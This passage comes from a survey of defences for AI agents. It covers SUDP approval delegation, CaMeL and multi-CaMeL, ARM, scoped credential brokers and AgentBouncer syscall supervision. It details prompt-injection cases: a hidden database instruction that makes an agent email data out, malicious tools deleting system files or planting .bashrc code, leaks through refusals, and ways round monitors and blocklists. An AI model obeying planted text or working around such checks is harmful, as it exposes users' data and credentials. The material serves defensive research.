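Yu and colleagues address this problem with SUDP, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol. The user authorises one specific operation, and a broker called the custodian carries it out. The custodian stores the user's tokens encrypted and cannot decrypt them without the user's help.

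That help comes from a passkey, a secret key that stays inside the user's phone or security device. The passkey can sign a message and produce a second key that unlocks the custodian's stored secrets. Suppose Ana's agent wants to merge pull request 57 in `acme/site`.

1. The agent writes its usual request to GitHub, with a reference to Ana's token in place of the token itself. The reference gives the agent no authority.
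2. The request becomes a description, *o*, in a fixed format. It includes the operation, the token to use, how many times the custodian may use it and when the permission expires.
3. The custodian creates a random value, *r*, that it will accept only once. It sends *o* and *r* to Ana's phone.
4. The phone shows Ana the operation. If she approves, her passkey signs the value *β* = H(*label* ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)), where H is a hash function, *label* is a fixed text that identifies the protocol, and ‖ means "followed by". In the same step, the passkey produces the key that unlocks the stored secrets.
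5. The phone sends the custodian a "grant" containing *o*, *r*, the signature and the unlocking key. The agent may relay the grant, but only in a form it cannot read.
6. The custodian marks *r* as used, checks that the permission has not expired and calculates *β* again from the description it received. It then checks Ana's signature against this value.
7. If the signature matches, the custodian decrypts the token, sends the request to GitHub and returns the result to the agent.

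If the agent changes *o* after Ana has approved it, the custodian calculates a different *β* and rejects the signature. If the agent resends an old grant, the custodian finds that it has already used *r*. Approval and access also depend on each other, because the custodian gets the unlocking key only when Ana signs.

Yu and colleagues prove that the protocol has these properties if its cryptography is sound and three other conditions hold. The description must include everything that affects the authority used, Ana's phone must display the description faithfully, and the custodian must carry out exactly what is described. Yu and colleagues left a computer-checked proof for later work.

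The first condition is easy to get wrong. If the merge request does not include the expected commit, Ana's signature covers only the pull request number, and SUDP does not prevent the merge race described earlier.

The protocol also relies on Ana's judgement. If the planted comment leads her agent to propose something harmful and she approves it, the custodian will carry it out. Nobody could pay close attention to hundreds of approval requests a day, so SUDP lets a user sign a standing grant for repeated operations, such as reading an inbox. Planted text can then lead the agent to misuse anything the grant covers. Yu and colleagues have not yet measured how people handle approval requests in real work.

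In a speed test, a request through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct one. The test used a passkey simulated in software and left out the time a person needs to read and decide, which will usually be much longer.

### Keeping planted text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, requires fewer decisions from the user. It tries to stop planted text from determining the agent's actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a program. A separate "quarantined" model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls, so it is the broker.

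If Ana asks for a summary of issue 41 to go to Ben, the planning model might write a program like this:

```python
issue = get_issue("acme/site", 41)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this issue", issue)
send_email(to="ben@acme.example", body=summary)
```

The planning model finishes the program before the interpreter fetches the issue, so it never reads the planted comment. The quarantined model reads the comment and may follow its instructions, but it can only produce a strange summary. The interpreter still calls `get_issue` once and `send_email` once, with the address the planning model wrote.

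However, untrusted text can still influence the data in a planned call. If Ana had asked the agent to email "whoever reported the issue", the program would take the address from the issue, where an attacker could have put a false one. So the interpreter labels each value with its origin and who may read it, and carries the labels over to anything it calculates from that value. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

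The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four settings (office work, Slack, banking and travel) and 35 goals that attackers pursue through planted text. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL stopped every attack of the kind it was meant to stop and completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without CaMeL. CaMeL's models also processed 2.82 times as much text as that agent and generated 2.73 times as much.

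How many tasks an agent can still complete under CaMeL depends heavily on the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 1.4% of the travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro but 74.3% with o4-mini-high. Attackers succeeded in none of 963 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of 963 with o4-mini-high. CaMeL makes unusual demands on a model, because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it.

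The policies may also provide much of CaMeL's protection and cause many of its failed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL with and without its policy checks. Without the checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one group succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL blocked every attack when the checks were on, but it completed far fewer tasks. The attacks in that group probably targeted the data in planned calls, since CaMeL's fixed program already prevents most attempts to add new calls.

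Some requests defeat the separation altogether. In one task in these runs, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policy checks off, the planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction from the file and called the matching tool, so whoever wrote the file controlled the agent. In one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original tests, the user had similarly asked the agent to make a payment that a document described. CaMeL's designers had excluded such cases because the user has asked the agent to obey the text. *The LLMbda Calculus* attributes the other success to a flaw in the scoring, which counted an honest quotation from a hotel review as an attack.

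### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but in many systems one agent gives tasks to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL can fail in such a system even if every agent uses it. They built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. They had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

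The first two agents followed their programs. The coordinating agent then copied the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent trusted everything in that request as coming from its user, including the untrusted text in the summary, so its planning model read the instruction and added a call to `send_email`.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and data, which only the running program can use. The interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instructions, and the data is sent with its labels.

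Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attack trials for each model and arrangement, without any CaMeL policies. The table gives the share of trials in which the attacker succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
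| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Without added defenses, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune, because stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in other tests. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced the success rate by another 3.2 points on average.

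AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so they cannot show how well a defence would resist an attacker who had studied it. Narisetty and colleagues note that attackers who adapted to twelve earlier defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences had originally reported almost no successful attacks. Those defences tried to make models recognise or resist malicious text. Systems that enforce rules outside the model may be harder to defeat, but few people have tested them against adaptive attacks.

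The tests so far are small. Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules, using one hand-written adaptive attack and a small model. Progent had reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. *PACE* (2026) describes a design that also tracks where data came from, and reports fewer successful attacks and more completed tasks than CaMeL on AgentDojo with three models. An automated search for better attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against an unprotected agent and in none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11.4%.

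### What the agent learns from an answer

A broker has to tell its client what happened, so it always passes some information back. A tool call's result can contain planted text, as issue 41 does, or new authority, such as a temporary download link. SUDP's custodian guarantees that its answer does not include the stored secrets, but Yu and colleagues note that a service's reply may contain other sensitive data, which the user has to consider when giving approval.

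Refusals can leak information too. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has read planted text and tries to open `/etc/shadow`. If the answer is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the agent learns that the file exists and can email this fact to the attacker. A system that tracks only data from successful calls would not flag the email, because the refused call returned no data.

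One such fact may matter little, but an agent can ask many questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million. Chinaei describes an attacker who tries a long list of files or services and uses the pattern of refusals to map what a system protects. The agent could also disguise what it learned before sending it, for example by passing it through a calculator tool.

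Chinaei's monitor, ARM, is a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers. It keeps a graph of tool calls, the data they returned and the calls it refused. When ARM refuses a call, it links that call to the agent's next one. It also refuses any new call that has such a link behind it. ARM has no access to the model's internals, so it treats each refusal as having influenced the next call.

He tested ARM on three attacks he wrote himself and compared it with a simpler version that only checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session.

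| Attack | Simpler version | ARM |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails what it learned from a refusal | Missed | Blocked |
| The agent reformats text from an untrusted email, then sends it on | Missed | Blocked |
| The agent writes to an untrusted address in an otherwise trusted contact record | Missed | Blocked |

The checks took less than a millisecond. But Chinaei chose each attack to show something the simpler version could not detect, so the result is weak evidence of how ARM would perform elsewhere. He did not run a standard benchmark or measure how often ARM blocks harmless calls. It could do so often, because an agent that mistypes a file name and is refused will normally try again, and ARM would refuse the second attempt whatever it contained. If ARM follows the published algorithm exactly, that refusal would count against the third attempt. Chinaei also acknowledges that ARM can miss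 an attack that uses the information several steps later.

His first test has another weakness. ARM refused to open `/etc/shadow` because the path was on a list of protected names. It never looked for the file and would have given the same refusal if the file had not existed, so the refusal revealed only ARM's own rule. This suggests that a gateway can take a simpler precaution by applying its policy before it contacts the service and giving the same answer for every forbidden object, whether or not the object exists. The agent can still learn what the policy forbids, but much less about the objects the service holds.

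Information can also escape through the number or timing of permitted calls. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a program that fetches a web page N times, where N is a secret number. Each request is harmless on its own, but anyone who can read the website's log can learn the number by counting them. A gateway can limit repetitions or combine the requests into one. It can also ask the user before a loop that depends on secret data makes any changes.

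### Mistakes in the broker's own code

A bug can also make a broker grant authority it shouldn't. If Ostia's broker passed the viewer a descriptor for Ana's keys instead of the one for `report.txt`, the viewer could read the keys, and no later check would catch the mistake.

The same risk arises whenever Chrome's browser process duplicates a handle into a renderer. Windows handles can refer to processes and threads as well as files, so duplicating the wrong one could let a hijacked renderer take control of a process outside the sandbox. The renderer's restricted token would not prevent this, because Windows checks access when a program opens an object, not each time it uses the handle.

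The identity a broker uses limits the damage such a bug can do. Because Ostia's broker acts as Ana, a mistake in its policy check cannot make it open a file she isn't allowed to read. But if the policy check fails in a gateway that holds an administrator's token, the agent can do whatever the administrator can.

Gateways that serve several people can also mix up their credentials. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents send requests at the same moment, and a bug attaches Ana's token to the request from Ben's agent. GitHub would accept the token, carry out Ben's request and log it under Ana's name, though neither agent had done anything wrong.

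### Many credentials in one place

A gateway that keeps tokens away from agents has to hold them itself. This makes it a more valuable target than any single agent, because an attacker who takes over the company's gateway may gain everybody's tokens, rather than just the use of Ana's through her agent.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| An agent that has a token | Use of the token from anywhere, until it expires or someone cancels it |
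| An agent behind a gateway | Whatever the gateway permits, for as long as the agent stays connected |
| A gateway that can read all its stored tokens | All the tokens, for every user and service |
| A copy of the data that SUDP's custodian stores | Nothing usable without a user's passkey |
| SUDP's custodian while it carries out an operation | The secrets that it has decrypted |

Encrypting the stored tokens doesn't help much if the gateway keeps the key beside them, since an attacker who copies the tokens can also copy the key. SUDP avoids this by deriving the key from the user's passkey each time. However, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls the custodian during an approved operation can read everything it decrypts. The custodian decrypts its whole store of secrets before selecting the one it needs, so Ana's approval of a single comment could expose all the tokens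 in the same store. Yu and colleagues suggest running the custodian on hardware that protects a program's memory from the rest of the machine. A standing grant makes a compromised custodian more dangerous, because the custodian's record of the grant includes the unlocking key.

Giving each client its own broker, as Ostia and gVisor do, can limit the damage. If an attacker takes over one broker through a malformed request, the other brokers' records and open files are in separate processes. For AI agents, a separate gateway for each user would also prevent most mix-ups like the one between Ana and Ben. But separate processes help little if they all use the same powerful token, because an attacker can get it by taking over any one of them.

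The credentials therefore need to be narrow as well. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker of about 160 lines for systems in which one agent gives tasks to another. For each task handed over, the broker issues a new token that covers only that task, expires soon and works only for the agent that receives it. An agent can't pass on more authority than it has.

A test of the broker used 2,000 randomly generated situations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. When agents passed on a broad token, a hijacked agent at the end of the chain could perform all 8,100. With the broker, it could perform only the actions its task required, an average of 1.5. This result follows directly from the design, so the test confirms that the code works but does not show how narrowly people would define tasks in practice. Real tasks are often vague, and a user who doesn't know in advance what an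 agent will need tends to grant too much.

The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens that Dantuluri and Sundi generated. It recognises its own tokens by a signature that depends on a secret only it knows. Anyone who stole that secret could issue tokens for any action, but the researchers assume that this does not happen. They did test a stolen token with an attacker who could impersonate the agent it belonged to, and the token worked.

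Narrow credentials also cannot prevent misuse within the task. If Ana's agent has a token that can only comment in `acme/site`, a planted comment can no longer make the agent copy the payroll files, but it can still make the agent post a false or malicious comment under Ana's name.

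## What is filtering still needed for, and how are the two combined?

A gateway receives a tool's name and arguments, but not the system calls the tool makes when it runs. Suppose Ana's coding agent has fixed a bug. To check its patch, a file that lists changes to code, it calls a tool named `validate_patch` with the patch's path. The name and path pass the gateway's checks, so the gateway allows the call. The tool checks the patch correctly, but it also deletes `/etc/gshadow`, a system file that holds scrambled passwords for user groups.

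This example comes from Joos and Pradel, whose AgentBouncer checks the system calls of AI coding tools. Delegation alone doesn't solve the problem, because if the gateway runs the tool itself, the hidden code gets the gateway's authority, which may be greater than the agent's. Something still has to restrict the code while it runs.

### How AgentBouncer decides

In Joos and Pradel's tests, tools ran in a container, with AgentBouncer outside it. When a tool makes a system call to use a file, start a program, open a connection or manage a process, Linux pauses the call and passes it to AgentBouncer. AgentBouncer reduces the call to an operation and a resource, such as `unlink("/etc/gshadow")` for the deletion. For files, it also records whether the tool is trying to read or write. It then works through these steps until one gives an answer.

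1. It looks for an earlier decision by its language model on the same request during the current task.
2. It compares the request with 60 preset rules, all of which allow something. For example, tools may run the programs in `/bin` and stop their own processes.
3. It checks whether the model has already approved everything in the same directory. The model might do this for a temporary folder where a test writes many files.
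4. It asks the model, which receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for it and the request.

The model judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. It should refuse anything unsafe, however useful, and be more cautious when the need is unclear. The answer can depend on the task. Changing the user's shell settings may require a tool to edit `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that run whenever the user opens a shell, but updating a project's documentation does not.

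A refused call fails with a permission error, and the tool keeps running. In the `validate_patch` example, AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent still finished its task.

The preset rules and stored decisions make this practical. An average task required 28,167 decisions, of which the model made only 7.8. Joos and Pradel estimate that asking the model for every decision would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task.

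The system call for a network connection shows only an address and a port, so downloading a software package and sending stolen data can look the same. AgentBouncer therefore makes tools send outside traffic through a proxy, which decrypts web requests so that the model can examine their destination and contents. In one attack, the model usually let a tool read a configuration file but blocked every attempt to send it to an outside server.

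### Testing it with 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of reaching the agent, and paired each attack with a real bug-fixing task. The goals included changing system files, stealing data and giving an attacker remote control.

| Route | How the attack starts | Success without a defence | Success with AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | The task description tells the agent to run a harmful command | 97.65% | 12.94% |
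| Malicious tool | The agent calls a tool with hidden code | 100% | 7.06% |
| Poisoned environment | The task description tells the agent to run a harmful script already on the machine | 100% | 15.29% |
| Poisoned repository | The agent runs the project's tests or loads its code | 100% | 7.06% |
| All routes | | 99.41% | 10.59% |

They also tested other defences on the same attacks, and on the same tasks with no attack.

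| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, using fixed rules | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| Llama Guard on the prompt | The agent's initial instructions | 84.12% | 75.29% |
| Llama Guard on tool calls | Each tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| Drift | Tool calls, using a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% |
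| AgentSentinel | System events after they happen | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls before they run | 10.59% | 72.94% |

When Llama Guard checked tool calls, it stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but it did so by refusing most of the agent's work. AgentSentinel could detect hidden actions, but it killed the process only afterwards, when 24 attacks had already taken full effect.

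AgentBouncer wrongly blocked at least one system call in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed as a result. Many programs can keep running after a system call is blocked. For example, `ls` lists files with their owners' names, and prints ID numbers instead if it cannot look up the names. AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds to tasks that otherwise took about a minute.

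When the language model was switched off and every unlisted request was refused, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its tasks. The model makes the sandbox usable, but its mistakes let some attacks through.

### What the remaining 10.59% means

The 36 successful attacks fell into 6 of the 17 categories. Most were actions that look harmless by themselves, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Five of the 20 attempts to put malicious code in `~/.bashrc` also succeeded, because the model receives a tool's request to write to a file but not the content to be written.

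Two attacks succeeded because of stored decisions. In one, the model allowed a harmless command to read a processor setting and extended the approval to everything in `/sys`, where Linux provides information about the machine. A malicious tool later read a different setting there without a new check by the model.

An attacker who knew this would choose the kinds of request that get through, and could keep trying. The attacks in the test were fixed, so an attacker who had studied AgentBouncer could succeed more often. However, many of the 36 did little damage on their own. A security boundary has to withstand whichever attack the attacker chooses, so AgentBouncer is better suited to reducing harm inside a boundary than to being the boundary. Joos and Pradel claim no formal guarantee and recommend also limiting what the agent can access.

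The AgentBouncer paper acknowledges one form of check-to-use race. If the model allows a tool to run a script and an attacker then overwrites the script, the stored decision still allows the new version to run. The paper points out that the new script would need further system calls to cause harm, and AgentBouncer would check those. This check gives less protection if a preset rule or an earlier approval already allows those calls.

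Joos and Pradel do not discuss the race in which a program changes a call's arguments while the monitor is checking the call. Whether AgentBouncer is vulnerable to this race depends on how it responds to the kernel.

### Letting a call continue or performing it

AgentBouncer relies on seccomp user notification, the Linux mechanism that suspends a client's system call and notifies a supervisor. A seccomp filter selects which calls to suspend.

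The supervisor can filter a client's call by telling the kernel to continue with it, or delegate the call by performing the operation itself and supplying the result.

Suppose the document viewer calls `open("/work/report.txt")` while a malicious document controls another of its threads.

| Step | The supervisor lets the call continue | The supervisor opens the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The kernel suspends the call and notifies the supervisor | The kernel suspends the call and notifies the supervisor |
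| 2 | The supervisor reads the path name and finds that the policy permits it | The supervisor copies the path name, confirms that the call is still waiting and finds that the policy permits it |
| 3 | The other thread changes the path name to `/home/ana/keys.txt` | The other thread changes the path name to `/home/ana/keys.txt` |
| 4 | The supervisor answers "continue" | The supervisor opens `/work/report.txt`, using its own copy of the path name |
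| 5 | The kernel reads the changed path name and opens Ana's keys with the viewer's rights | The supervisor installs the descriptor for the report in the viewer |

Because of this race, the Linux man-pages warn against using the "continue" answer to enforce a security policy. Jann Horn of Google reported the need for a clearer warning, according to the change that added it.

The Linux man-pages describe a safe use of filtering. A supervisor can let a call continue if the kernel, or some other protection, would still block any harmful call the program could make by changing the arguments. For example, the supervisor can let a program in a container mount a temporary file system, which the program has the right to do. If the program then changes the request to mount a disk, the kernel refuses because the container lacks that privilege.

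When the supervisor performs the call, it must look up the path safely, as in Ostia. It must also handle interruptions. If a signal interrupts the client's call, the client may reuse the memory that held the path name, and the supervisor could read unrelated data and act on it. According to the Linux man-pages, the supervisor should therefore check that the call is still waiting after every read from the client's memory, before using what it read.

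Joos and Pradel write that approved calls "proceed as usual", which suggests that AgentBouncer replies "continue". If so, a malicious tool could request a harmless file, then change the path name while AgentBouncer is checking the request. AgentBouncer's language model takes 3.3 seconds on average to respond, whereas the gaps that Watson exploited in one filter often lasted only a few microseconds.

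AgentBouncer's requirement for Linux 5.14 suggests that it may open some files itself, because that was the first version that let a supervisor install a descriptor and answer the call in a single step. None of the attacks that Joos and Pradel describe involves this race, so their results don't settle the question.

### What K23 and Secpoline improve

Sending each call to another process takes time. To avoid this delay, some newer systems put the monitor in the program's own process and replace the instructions that make system calls with jumps to the monitor. Ostia's emulation library used a similar technique, but Ostia's security didn't depend on that library. A monitor that enforces a policy has to catch every call, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor.

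*Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to avoid two such systems, zpoline and lazypoline. Linux loads their monitors because of a setting in the program's environment, so a program can start another one with an empty environment, and the new program runs unmonitored. The paper's own test program did this by accident. Both systems also miss system calls that a program makes before the monitor loads, and both can damage a program by mistaking other data for a system call instruction.

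Their replacement, K23, works in two phases. Developers first run the program on harmless inputs and record which instructions make system calls. There are usually few such instructions. The command `pwd`, which prints the current directory, has 7, and the database Redis has 92. When the program runs in actual use, a separate process intercepts its system calls from the first instruction until K23's monitor loads inside the program and takes over. The monitor replaces only the recorded instructions and uses a slower kernel feature to catch calls from any others.

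K23 makes interception more complete, but Gómez Moreno and colleagues assume that something else protects the monitor's memory. *Secpoline*, by Sturm, Schelfhout and colleagues, provides that protection with memory protection keys, a processor feature that divides a process's memory into regions. Secpoline makes the monitor's region inaccessible while the program's own code is running.

Secpoline also copies data from the program's memory into protected memory before checking it, which J2 needed a kernel module to do. The copy prevents a race only if the kernel then uses it too, and Sturm and colleagues do not explain how Secpoline ensures this. The kernel cannot read the monitor's private memory while carrying out a call for the program, so the copy would need to be in a region that the program can read but not change, which Secpoline does have.

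In tests by Sturm and colleagues, Secpoline slowed file compression by 1.88% and slowed a download with very frequent system calls by 25.86%. The prototype has about 5,800 lines of code, more than all the trusted code in J2. Developers can also load large existing programs into the monitor, such as ProxySQL, a database proxy with more than 2 million lines. The researchers assume that any such code has no exploitable bugs.

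Neither K23 nor Secpoline takes away the program's authority. The monitor and the program share a process, so the kernel gives both the same rights. Better interception also doesn't stop a path name from being changed to refer to a different file, so a monitor built on either system still has to open files safely, as Ostia's broker does.

### Choosing a design for each operation

There is little direct evidence about which kind of protection works best for AI agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation and access control on the same benchmark. The choices below therefore rest mainly on how the mechanisms work.

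| Operation | Suitable design | Reason | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote actions that need a credential, such as merging a pull request | Delegation through a tool for that operation | The agent never holds the token, and the gateway can name the exact commit to merge | Planted text can lead the agent to request something harmful that the policy permits |
| General code execution, such as running a project's tests | An isolated environment with a system call filter | The code can do too many different things for a broker to offer a tool for each | The code may exploit a kernel bug, or make a harmful call that looks ordinary |
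| Frequent reads and writes | A broker opens the file, and the program then uses the descriptor directly | One check covers thousands of operations | Nobody checks what the program writes, and it keeps access until it closes the descriptor |
| Programs that nobody can change | The sandbox redirects their system calls to a broker | The program can make its usual calls | The broker may imitate the kernel wrongly, or the sandbox may fail to redirect a call |

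For general code, a list of forbidden commands is a poor substitute for a system call filter. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, which used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub. It found 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

Isolation can fail too. Rashidi cites a bug called Leaky Vessels in runc, a widely used program for running containers. The bug left open a descriptor for a directory on the host, which a malicious container could use to reach the host's files. The container could do this without permission to open the directory because it already had the descriptor.

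### One design with both

Suppose Ana wants her agent to fix a bug in `acme/site`, run the tests and open a pull request. She could combine filtering and delegation as follows.

1. The agent and its tools run in a container with a copy of the repository. It contains no GitHub token and none of Ana's personal files, and network rules close the other routes out.
2. A fixed seccomp filter blocks calls that the tools never need, such as mounting disks.
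3. A supervisor examines calls that use files or start programs, as AgentBouncer does. It can let calls inside the container continue, because a changed path name still cannot reach Ana's files.
4. If a tool needs a file from outside, such as the company's coding guidelines, the supervisor opens it for reading and installs the descriptor. Linux allows only one supervisor of this kind per thread, so the same process has to do both jobs.
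5. A gateway outside the container holds the GitHub token. It offers one tool that opens a pull request and another that merges a commit Ana has approved.
6. A filter limits the gateway's own system calls, much as gVisor's filters restrict its Sentry and Gofer.

If the agent now calls the malicious `validate_patch` tool, its hidden code can try several things.

| What the hidden code tries | What happens |
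|---|---|
| Delete `/etc/gshadow` | The supervisor will probably refuse. If it doesn't, the code damages only the container's copy, and Ana can start a new container |
| Open `/home/ana/keys.txt` by changing a path name after the check | The file is not in the container |
| Steal the GitHub token | The container has no token |
| Send its own request to the gateway | The gateway applies the same checks as it does to the agent's requests |
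| Add malicious code to the website | The supervisor allows it, because changing the website's code is part of the task |

The agent could then propose the malicious code in an ordinary pull request. Joos and Pradel acknowledge that code that runs only later, for example in an automated job, may not look unsafe when a tool writes it. Ana has to find the malicious code when she reviews the pull request, because the gateway will merge whichever commit she approves.
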